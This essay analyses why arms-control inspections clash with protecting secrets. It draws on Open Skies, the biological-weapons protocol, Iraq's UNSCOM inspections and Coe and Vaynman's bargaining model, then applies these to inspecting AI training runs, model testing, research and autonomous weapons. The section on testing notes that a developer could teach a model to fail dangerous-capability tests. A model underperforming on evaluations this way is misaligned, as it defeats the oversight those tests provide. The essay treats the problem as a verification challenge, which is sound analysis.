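Fear of spying held back inspection agreements long before AI. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as espionage, a complaint Iraq later made about UN inspectors. The same problem arose in the 1963 test-ban talks, where negotiators bargained over three or seven inspections a year. Daley notes that inspections created opportunities to spy as well as to reassure. A team sent to examine a suspicious tremor might pass railways, airfields and military bases on the way, even if the tremor turned out to be an earthquake.

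Khrushchev's offer of three inspections suggests that Moscow could tolerate some. But each extra visit would have given Washington more confidence and exposed more of the Soviet Union, so a dispute about confidence was also a dispute about exposure. The two governments had other disagreements too, so fear of spying was probably only part of the reason the talks failed.

By July 2001, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, had spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to strengthen compliance. Their chairman's draft would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to some of them. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. He said that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk",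 according to the text in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by the State Department.

On security, Mahley argued that the United States had the most at risk because it had described a larger programme of biodefence, or protection against biological attack, than any other participant. If states had to declare only part of this work, a cheat could hide forbidden research in the rest, but having to declare all of it would make the risk to sensitive information "truly unbearable".

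Mahley's commercial argument was that a plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and that the ordinary arrangement of its equipment could reveal why it was more efficient than its competitors. The draft let companies protect such information, but he thought they could never be sure that inspectors hadn't worked it out anyway. Heavy use of the protections might also arouse suspicion. A company that then faced a false accusation might have to disclose secrets to clear its name, and could lose business before it did.

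Several of Mahley's other reasons had little to do with secrets. The United States had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and they changed too often for any list to stay accurate, so he expected visits to a small selection to do little to deter a violator. Some delegations wanted to end separate export controls for members of the protocol, which the United States would not accept. The draft also did not meet conditions that the administration considered necessary for Senate approval. Mahley objected, too, to proposals to define terms in the convention or restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

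Leakage may not have been the only reason for the refusal. Mahley claimed that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, the protocol would have been worth little to Washington even if no secrets had leaked. He contrasted the protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States supported although it provides for regular visits to industrial plants. Relatively few plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognisable, so the parties could declare and visit them all. American officials were evidently willing to risk some secrets when they expected real assurance in return.

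Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake that rested on illogical assessments. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, had also disagreed with it when he testified to Congress earlier that month. The published version of Mahley's own testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), quotes Leonard's view that completing the protocol would enhance American security despite its clear imperfections. The negotiations might have failed even with American support, because other governments were holding out for concessions.

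### Who has more to lose

During the final session, one delegation asked the others to delete all references to commercial secrets, arguing that only a few advanced countries needed to worry about them. Mahley quoted the remark as an example of what was wrong with the talks, but it had some merit, because the same inspection can harm one party much more than another.

A country that leads in AI has better methods to lose, and its rival can use them immediately. Suppose inspections reveal one training method in each country, and the leader's is worth a year of progress while the follower's is worth three months. Each side has lost one secret, but the leader's advantage has shrunk by nine months.

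The state that is behind in AI also has secrets to protect, including its weaknesses. Chinese developers rely to varying degrees on American Nvidia chips, data centres abroad and processors from China's Huawei, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In November 2026 Washington extended its chip controls to some overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, who said that losing all access to such data centres could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Most agreements on compute would require inspectors to have a full inventory of China's chips, which would show American officials how well their controls were working and where to tighten them.

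How much a state loses through inspection also depends on what its rivals already know. Anyone can learn a good deal about American data centres from planning applications, company accounts and the press, so inspectors might add relatively little. A more secretive government gives up more when it first admits inspectors, as the Soviet Union would have in 1963. The same is probably true of China today, at least for the location of sites and the military work done there. Still, outsiders can learn some things about Chinese AI without inspections. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents to describe how Chinese organisations train models on the outputs of American ones.

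American officials might therefore worry most about revealing model weights and methods, while Chinese officials might worry most about revealing how much compute they have, where it is and where it came from. Each government could sincerely believe it had more to lose from the same inspection, and negotiators would have no common measure for comparing the two losses to prove either one wrong.

### What inspection would add to theft

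A rival with good spies and hackers may already be able to get these secrets, in which case inspections might do the host little further harm. That harm depends on marginal leakage, the difference between what the rival would learn with inspections and what it would learn without them. If, hypothetically, a rival had a 70% chance of stealing a model's weights without inspections and a 72% chance with them, inspections would add two percentage points of risk.

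There is some evidence that theft would have been easy, at least until recently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) used a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. It reported that in September 2024 no AI company met the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, let alone the leading state hackers covered by the top of the scale. Companies have had two years to improve since then. Insiders were a practical concern too. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

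The main accusations of 2026 concern distillation, a way of copying a model without a break-in. A developer questions a powerful model, collects the answers and uses them to train its own model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict the training of competing models on their models' outputs. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Expansión's *La guerra tecnológica escala* (2026).

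On 8 September three American security agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that the companies had sent requests through intermediaries to disguise their origin and got AI models to reveal reasoning that the providers keep hidden. They described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this wording is hedged and does not say that Beijing directed the campaigns.

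If these allegations are even roughly right, customers can already extract far more from a released model than a narrow inspection channel could carry. Assuming an average of 4,000 characters per answer, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleges would total about 512 billion bits. A channel limited to 1,000 bits a day would take 1.4 million years to carry that much. Such a channel would therefore add almost nothing to what customers can already extract about the abilities of a model on sale.

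For most other secrets it could be much larger. The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Distillation also can't reveal which sites do military work, how their power supplies might fail or what an unreleased model can do. It's unclear how much it has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

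Stolen information is also harder to trust. The September advisory suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A laboratory could likewise leave false files for hackers to find, but showing false files to treaty inspectors would break the agreement. A rival would therefore have more reason to believe its inspectors than its spies. Inspections might also make theft easier, since an inspector who learned which machines held the weights and how the laboratory guarded them could save hackers months of work.

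On 9 September China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as groundless in fact and in law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and said American companies' research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also quotes the ministry's complaint that Washington, by having security agencies make the charge, was tying individual companies' interests to national security. The ministry offered to discuss AI risks with the United States but promised "resolute countermeasures" against any action to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvements to changes in the model's architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Chinese officials had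 been a little more flexible at a meeting in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

The dispute could make American officials more or less willing to accept inspections. They might conclude that they have little left to protect, or that a government that tolerated copying on this scale should not send inspectors into American laboratories. Chinese officials, who accuse Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, might suspect American inspectors of looking for what to restrict next. Neither government has had to decide yet whether to accept inspections. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue and incident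 channel they agreed to in September 2026 include no verification.

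## Why proof of compliance and protection of secrets conflict

Most governments fear both that others will cheat and that inspections will expose their own secrets. The first fear gives them a reason to demand inspections anywhere at any time, but the second gives them a reason to refuse inspections altogether. An agreement also has to satisfy at least two governments. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

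Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that leaves them equally safe for less money. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely make one because of the transparency-security trade-off: openness sufficient to prove compliance may also give the other side a military advantage. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

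### The model

In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. They dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as control of a territory. In each period, A either offers a division of it or starts a conflict, which means any costly step to preserve A's power, from sanctions or an arms build-up to invasion. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can then try to arm at a cost k, and it succeeds with probability λ. Success makes B stronger, so A must then offer more to avoid a conflict.

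A learns at once if B's attempt succeeds, but detects a failed attempt only with probability τ. While B is closed to monitors, τ depends on A's own satellites and spies. Admitting monitors raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, because inspectors can find a base's weak points or recruit informants. A leaked AI training method would similarly help A in an arms race.

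Without a deal, B stays closed even though A knows that B is arming, because secrecy protects B's strength in a conflict.

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers better terms in return. If A's own intelligence is good enough, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, which has to meet two conditions. The first is that secret arming must not pay:

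δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here N is what B could expect once armed, P is what B could expect if A caught it, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next period. S is the surplus, meaning what the deal saves the two sides compared with punishment, and is the most A can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is that reward multiplied by the chance that A catches B cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The smallest τ that meets this condition is τ_min.

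The second condition is that neither side should do better by abandoning the deal openly. Rearranged slightly, it is:

W(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B is open to inspection, and it rises as inspections reveal more. R is what B could expect from expelling the monitors and then trying to arm. The right side is the value of the whole dispute over all future periods. Each side must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it, so W(τ) and R together can't exceed that value. The largest τ that meets this condition is τ_max.

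An open deal is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max, where τ_min is the least openness that would deter B from cheating and τ_max is the most B could allow without tempting A to exploit it. If τ_min is larger, any openness great enough to deter B would also tempt A.

### A case that works and one that doesn't

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole dispute is worth 10. A conflict with a closed and unarmed B would give A 5.5 and B 4, and destroy the remaining 0.5. Once armed, B could expect 8. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success, and A's satellites and spies would detect 20% of failed attempts.

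If B expelled the monitors and tried to arm, its expected payoff would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.1/0.9, or about 4.29. That leaves at most 5.71 for A, only 0.21 more than A could get from a conflict with B if B were closed to inspection. The deal therefore collapses if inspections expose enough to raise A's expected payoff from conflict by more than 0.21.

| | Inspections expose little | Inspections expose a lot |
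|---|---|---|
| Shift in conflict value from B to A per 10 points of extra detection | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Least detection that deters B (τ_min) | 55% | 61% |
| Most detection B can safely allow (τ_max) | 90% | 43% |
| Workable range | 55% to 90% | None |

These numbers are invented, and the two cases differ only in how much B exposes for each gain in detection. In the first case, inspectors who caught 70% of attempts would satisfy both states. In the second, inspectors good enough to deter B would also make it worthwhile for A to attack, so B would never let them in. (τ_min is also higher in the second case, because an A with better prospects in a conflict has less to gain from rewarding B.)

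If inspections exposed nothing, 53% detection would be enough and there would be no upper limit. Coe and Vaynman prove that without leakage some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would respond to arming at least as quickly under a deal as without one. But this result assumes that B can't arm much in a single period before A reacts. That assumption fits battleships better than AI, because a state that already had the chips might finish a forbidden training run within two weeks and keep a copy of the model.

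The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate would change little, but that a high rate would make deals harder because honest states would sometimes be punished. In their online appendix, both states can arm and inspect. If the trade-off is too severe for either one, a mutual deal is impossible, even if the other would readily accept inspections.

### Iraq and the UN inspectors

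Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical periods. In one, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, both fears were justified. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), were responsible for inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the burden of proof was on Iraq, which had to make full declarations before the Council would lift sanctions.

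Iraq did cheat at first. It hid much of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered this only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* recounts that Iraq destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, but did so in secret, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. A CIA review, which PJ Media (2012) quotes, later concluded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate, but by then Iraq had lied too often for many people to believe it.

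Meanwhile, inspectors from the UN commission UNSCOM were helping to spy on Iraq. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), the United States intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial receivers, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. In 1998, a new device sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of it back to UNSCOM, according to *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* (The Irish Times).

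UNSCOM knew about that operation and had a use for it, because the same security forces were hiding evidence from inspectors, but it did not know about another. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Technicians had hidden antennas in UN equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with finding banned weapons (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided it was worth taking, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Mother Jones (1999).

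The evidence for the first operation is firmer than the evidence for the second. The Clinton administration confirmed the first, while reports of the second relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials also denied that the eavesdropping was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam.

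Saddam had good reason to doubt such denials. Washington was covertly helping his opponents try to remove him, and Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors most needed to see the places that were most dangerous for him to show. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so questioning its staff about weapons could also reveal how to get past his guards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

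In December 1998 the head of UNSCOM reported that Iraq was blocking inspections and withdrew his staff. American and British forces then began bombing. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that Saddam Hussein's sleeping quarters were one of the main targets on the first night. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

Iraq's increased cooperation shortly before the 2003 invasion sometimes made matters worse. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents, which he presented as proof of concealment. A Pentagon study, described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that he had misread an attempt to comply.

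Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspectors had posed no danger to Saddam's regime, he would have let them go anywhere and the war would not have happened. The recordings and the pattern of blocked visits are strong evidence that Saddam feared for his safety. But he had other reasons to hold back. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that both new admissions and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions less likely, so the regime never settled how much to reveal. The regime also struggled to control its officials, some of whom still behaved as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

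The claim about the war is much weaker. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into a security school, which holds that Washington invaded mainly to remove a threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American power. If the hegemony school is right, perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion at modest cost, as evidence that thorough inspection was feasible. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, which gave it a freedom that no treaty inspectors would have.

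### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much each side could see without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and British naval officials were confident they would hear about a new one without inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. The Allies had already shown that such inspections were possible when they supervised German disarmament after the First World War.

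Confidential cabinet papers provide unusually good evidence of why Britain refused inspections. The navy warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers particularly worried about France, which was relying on a British promise of protection against Germany. Inspections might have revealed that Britain couldn't keep the promise. Britain therefore most wanted to hide its weakness from a friendly country, a complication that the two-state model leaves out.

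Coe and Vaynman compare a failed Cold War negotiation with a successful one. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' strategic weapons at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American production plants either. SALT I, signed in 1972, required no inspections. Satellites could count the silos and submarines it limited, but not the missiles themselves, which it left out.

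Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites for the change, but their appendix suggests another reason. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in the Soviet Union's numerical disadvantage, whereas by 1972 the Soviets had largely caught up. The appendix also misdates SALT I to 1979, making the gap between the two negotiations fifteen years instead of eight. Satellites therefore had less time to improve than the appendix implies, and American ones were already photographing the Soviet Union in 1964.

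Their second comparison is more convincing because it concerns two rounds of the same negotiation. Both superpowers wanted to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles, but these travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As an agreement came closer, American officials realised what this would let Soviet inspectors see. They nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspectors.

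The second round produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which provided for narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, the permitted SS-25 missile had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. American engineers therefore designed an X-ray sensor that could tell the two missiles apart by their second stages without opening the canister. The Soviet Union later complained that the sensor took images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

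Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose from inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions, "all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. They had come to suspect that military secrecy protected the generals from embarrassment more than the country from attack.

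Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three tests account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of the spending was caused by the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets.

### Better sensors and better spies

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that whether better sensors make agreement easier depends on where states use them and what else they collect. In the numerical example, if satellites improved enough to raise A's unaided detection rate from 20% to above 53%, the two states could make a closed deal and B would have to expose nothing new. But a sensor that B had to allow into its bases might collect much more than A needed, and so turn the workable case into the unworkable one.

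For sensors that need the host's consent, Vaynman emphasises "demonstrable control", which means that the two sides can limit what an instrument collects and the host can confirm that the limit holds. A host can decide when an inspector arrives and which rooms to unlock, but it can't stop the inspector from turning around or remembering what was there. A fixed camera is easier to control, but to prove that it records only what it should, its owner may have to reveal how it works, and the best equipment is often secret. Old, well-understood instruments may therefore be more acceptable than new ones.

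New technology also affects what B can conceal. Inspections become safer for B if the technology helps it hide secrets unrelated to the treaty, but A will demand more openness if the technology helps B hide violations.

By the same reasoning, Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely, because they let states observe more without anyone's permission and because governments can publish commercial images as evidence without exposing their own spy satellites. She thinks drones would help when a state flies them outside the other's territory, but drones allowed inside could collect almost anything. She expects 3D printing to have mixed effects.

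She is most pessimistic about AI as a monitoring tool. It could search images and records faster than any team of analysts, though it might fail in unexpected ways. But a host would struggle to work out what a rival's secret algorithm could infer from the data it handed over. AI could also help a cheat produce convincing fakes. She concludes that AI would make agreements less likely. This is a reasoned forecast, and she does not measure how large the competing effects are. It also predates the current generation of AI models, which have made the concern about what AI could infer harder to dismiss.

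### Daley's feedback loop

In the model, the trade-off is fixed when the two sides start to bargain. Daley argues that for AI it may get worse as they bargain. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Officials and politicians in the rival state use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of espionage. Improvements in AI could speed up the cycle, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data and better algorithms make it harder to know which training runs matter.

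The best-supported link is that fear of espionage leads states to restrict access. It appears in Saddam's recordings and in British cabinet papers, and American officials showed the same fear when they backed away from their own "anytime, anywhere" proposal.

Restricted access also left doubt in Iraq, but it was not the only cause. Inspectors removed most of Iraq's banned weapons despite the obstruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, but few people outside the country believed they had. Powell's mistake shows that a suspicious government can even take cooperation for concealment. More access might therefore have reduced the doubt less than Daley's loop implies.

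Doubt leads governments to demand more access in some cases but not in others. The United States kept asking Iraq for more access throughout the 1990s. But it dropped its demand for inspections in the negotiations that led to SALT I, and it reduced its demands in the INF talks while knowing that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations. Governments can also accept the uncertainty, or they can respond with force, as the United States and Britain did against Iraq in 1998.

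Iraq's case strongly supports the final link, that greater access leads to greater fear. According to TIME, UNSCOM gradually moved from monitoring into espionage because Iraq was hiding weapons, and the espionage then gave Iraq a better reason to hide them. But Soviet leaders who looked closely at the proposed inspections in 1986 became less afraid of them.

Iraq is therefore the only one of these cases in which the whole loop seems to have operated, and there one side was trying to overthrow the other's government. Whether AI would accelerate the loop is conjecture, and so is the proposed remedy, filterability. This means monitoring that shows whether the host is complying without exposing its secrets, in a way the host can check. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether it would work for advanced computing against a hostile state.

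A loop of demands for access also doesn't have to grow without limit. If each demand led to another half its size, all the demands together would add up to only twice the first. If each were larger than the last, the talks would collapse. Daley doesn't estimate which is more likely for AI, and there is no AI inspection agreement on which to base an estimate.

### How far the conflict can be reduced

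States do sign treaties with inspections, such as New START and the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that states do so when the trade-off is mild. This explanation could be circular if the main evidence of a mild trade-off were that the states had signed. The INF case partly avoids this problem because the Politburo reassessed the danger more than a year before the treaty. A better test would be to measure how much various inspections would expose, then predict which negotiations would succeed.

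Openness might also reassure a rival in ways the model excludes, because the model assumes that both sides already know everything except whether B is trying to arm. Real governments often misjudge each other's strength and intentions, and inspectors might find a rival weaker or more cautious than their leaders had feared. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state would publish any information that helped it, with or without a treaty, but a rival may not believe that information until its own inspectors have checked it. In 1986, one Soviet adviser also favoured inspections because they would let Moscow observe American forces, which could offset some of what Moscow exposed.

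Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off by limiting what inspectors see or report. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases, where inspections might have helped the United States choose targets. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but this safeguard would fail if a government infiltrated the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM.

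A broader ban can also be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and watched for violations without inspectors, though at an enormous cost to their economies. The MIRI draft would take a less extreme approach of this kind to AI by prohibiting large clusters of chips outside monitored facilities, whatever their owners used them for.

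Inspections may help deter cheating even if they don't detect more of it. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that inspectors close off the cheapest places to build weapons, so a cheat has to use more expensive ones. In the numerical example where inspections expose a lot, suppose the inspectors' presence doubles the cost of each secret attempt to arm from 0.1 to 0.2. The detection rate needed to deter B then falls from 61% to about 30%. The most detection B can safely allow remains 43%, because B could still expel the inspectors and arm at the original cost. Detection rates between about 30% and 43% would therefore both deter B and be safe for it to allow, whereas no rate did both before.

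## Which AI activities are hardest to inspect safely

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how a severe trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets can prevent a deal, but it doesn't explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of the difference to two properties, which they call distinguishability and integration.

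Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the size and shape of the two versions, how manufacturers build them, where owners deploy them, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The harder it is to tell military and civilian uses apart, the more closely a state must watch its rival to detect cheating.

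Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industries use a technology. Inspectors who come to check one use of a widespread technology will see others, because the same parts go into weapons outside the agreement or because those weapons are kept nearby. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could show how many military drones a country might build in a war. Inspecting a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

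Vaynman and Volpe make a prediction for each combination of the two properties:

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prediction | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Agreements that avoid inspections or restrict them tightly | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
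| Hard to tell apart | Low | Narrow agreements with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | High | A "dead zone" without workable agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 |

They tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. This gave them 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time.

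Long-range rockets are one example. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites with making the SALT I missile agreement possible, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and civilian rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the civilian rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The two explanations are compatible, since satellite images help only if the forbidden object looks different from the permitted one.

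Satellites became harder to classify. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would be impossible to verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspections disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

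Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Yet states admit inspectors to them. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no fears about secrets outside the civilian nuclear programme. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

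The cases fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, often from records of the same negotiations whose outcomes they wanted to explain. They treat at least five cases as neutral. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention in favour of the theory because it has no effective verification, although it is an agreement in the dead zone.

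### Applying the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a system's purpose will probably be hidden in its code, and armed forces and businesses will use AI in so many other systems that they will refuse to show the code to a rival. But AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied. They excluded components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, so their pessimism about AI is an extension of their theory rather than a finding.

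The forecast also treats AI as a single technology, whereas an agreement would cover particular activities. Some agreements would not need to separate military from civilian uses. For example, a cap on the size of training runs would apply to everyone, so inspectors would need to tell large runs from small ones but could ignore their purpose. The more useful question for AI is therefore how easily inspectors can tell forbidden activities from permitted ones.

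| Activity | What an inspector would have to see | Secrets beside it | A narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | How many chips worked together, for how long and on what | Model weights, training methods, customers' and military work | Did any run exceed the limit? |
| Testing and release of models | The model, its test results and the version in use | Weights, safeguards, test questions | Is the model in use the one that passed? |
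| AI research | Code, experiments and what staff are working on | The research itself | Does any large run use an unapproved method? |
| Weapons and command systems | What software can order, and whether it has changed | Performance, weak points, chain of command | Can an order to fire come from anyone but a human? |

### Testing, release and research

It is usually obvious when a company has released a model, and a foreign government can often try the model as an ordinary customer. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to check. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has no equivalent way to prove that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its developer taught it to fail. To tell which, inspectors might need the model's weights or a record of its training.

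Inspectors would also have to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare the model for them. Checking only whether the model in use is the one that passed avoids most of these problems. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the two models without learning how either works. They would still have to trust the original test and decide whether to retest the model each time the developer adjusted it.

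Research is harder to inspect safely because inspectors often need to examine the secret itself. They can count the operations in a training run without reading the algorithm, but they can't judge whether a research idea is forbidden without learning what it is. Harack and colleagues think monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible, and they expect checks on staff to expose far more than checks on hardware. A state could credibly account for one team's work, but it would struggle to prove that no other team was doing forbidden work.

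*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that inspectors check only the code of large training runs for unapproved methods. This would protect most of a laboratory's unfinished work, but inspectors would learn nothing about an idea until someone tried it on a large scale. Research is therefore probably the hardest of the four activities to detect. Weapons are easier to find, but inspecting them could reveal more that an enemy could use in battle.

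### Weapons under human or software control

Suppose an agreement banned drones from attacking without a human decision. A permitted drone and a forbidden one might have the same airframe, camera and missile, and differ only in their software, which the owner could change as soon as the inspectors left. Telling military drones from civilian ones would not help, because both are military.

Inspectors who read all of a drone's code might be able to establish what it could do on the day of the inspection. But they might also learn which targets it recognises, how it responds to jamming and when it abandons an attack. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures.

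*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes inspecting only part of a weapon. The owner would divide the weapon's systems into verification zones, which inspectors could examine, and quarantine zones, which would stay closed. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI. On a drone, the system that releases weapons would be in a verification zone, while fuel management and the operating system could stay in quarantine.

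Inspectors would then trace where the weapon-release system gets its instructions. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, they couldn't rule out AI control. The owner could prevent such orders by keeping the zones physically disconnected, or by sending every instruction through a checkpoint, a short program that inspectors could read. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI supply target coordinates but block it from giving the order to fire.

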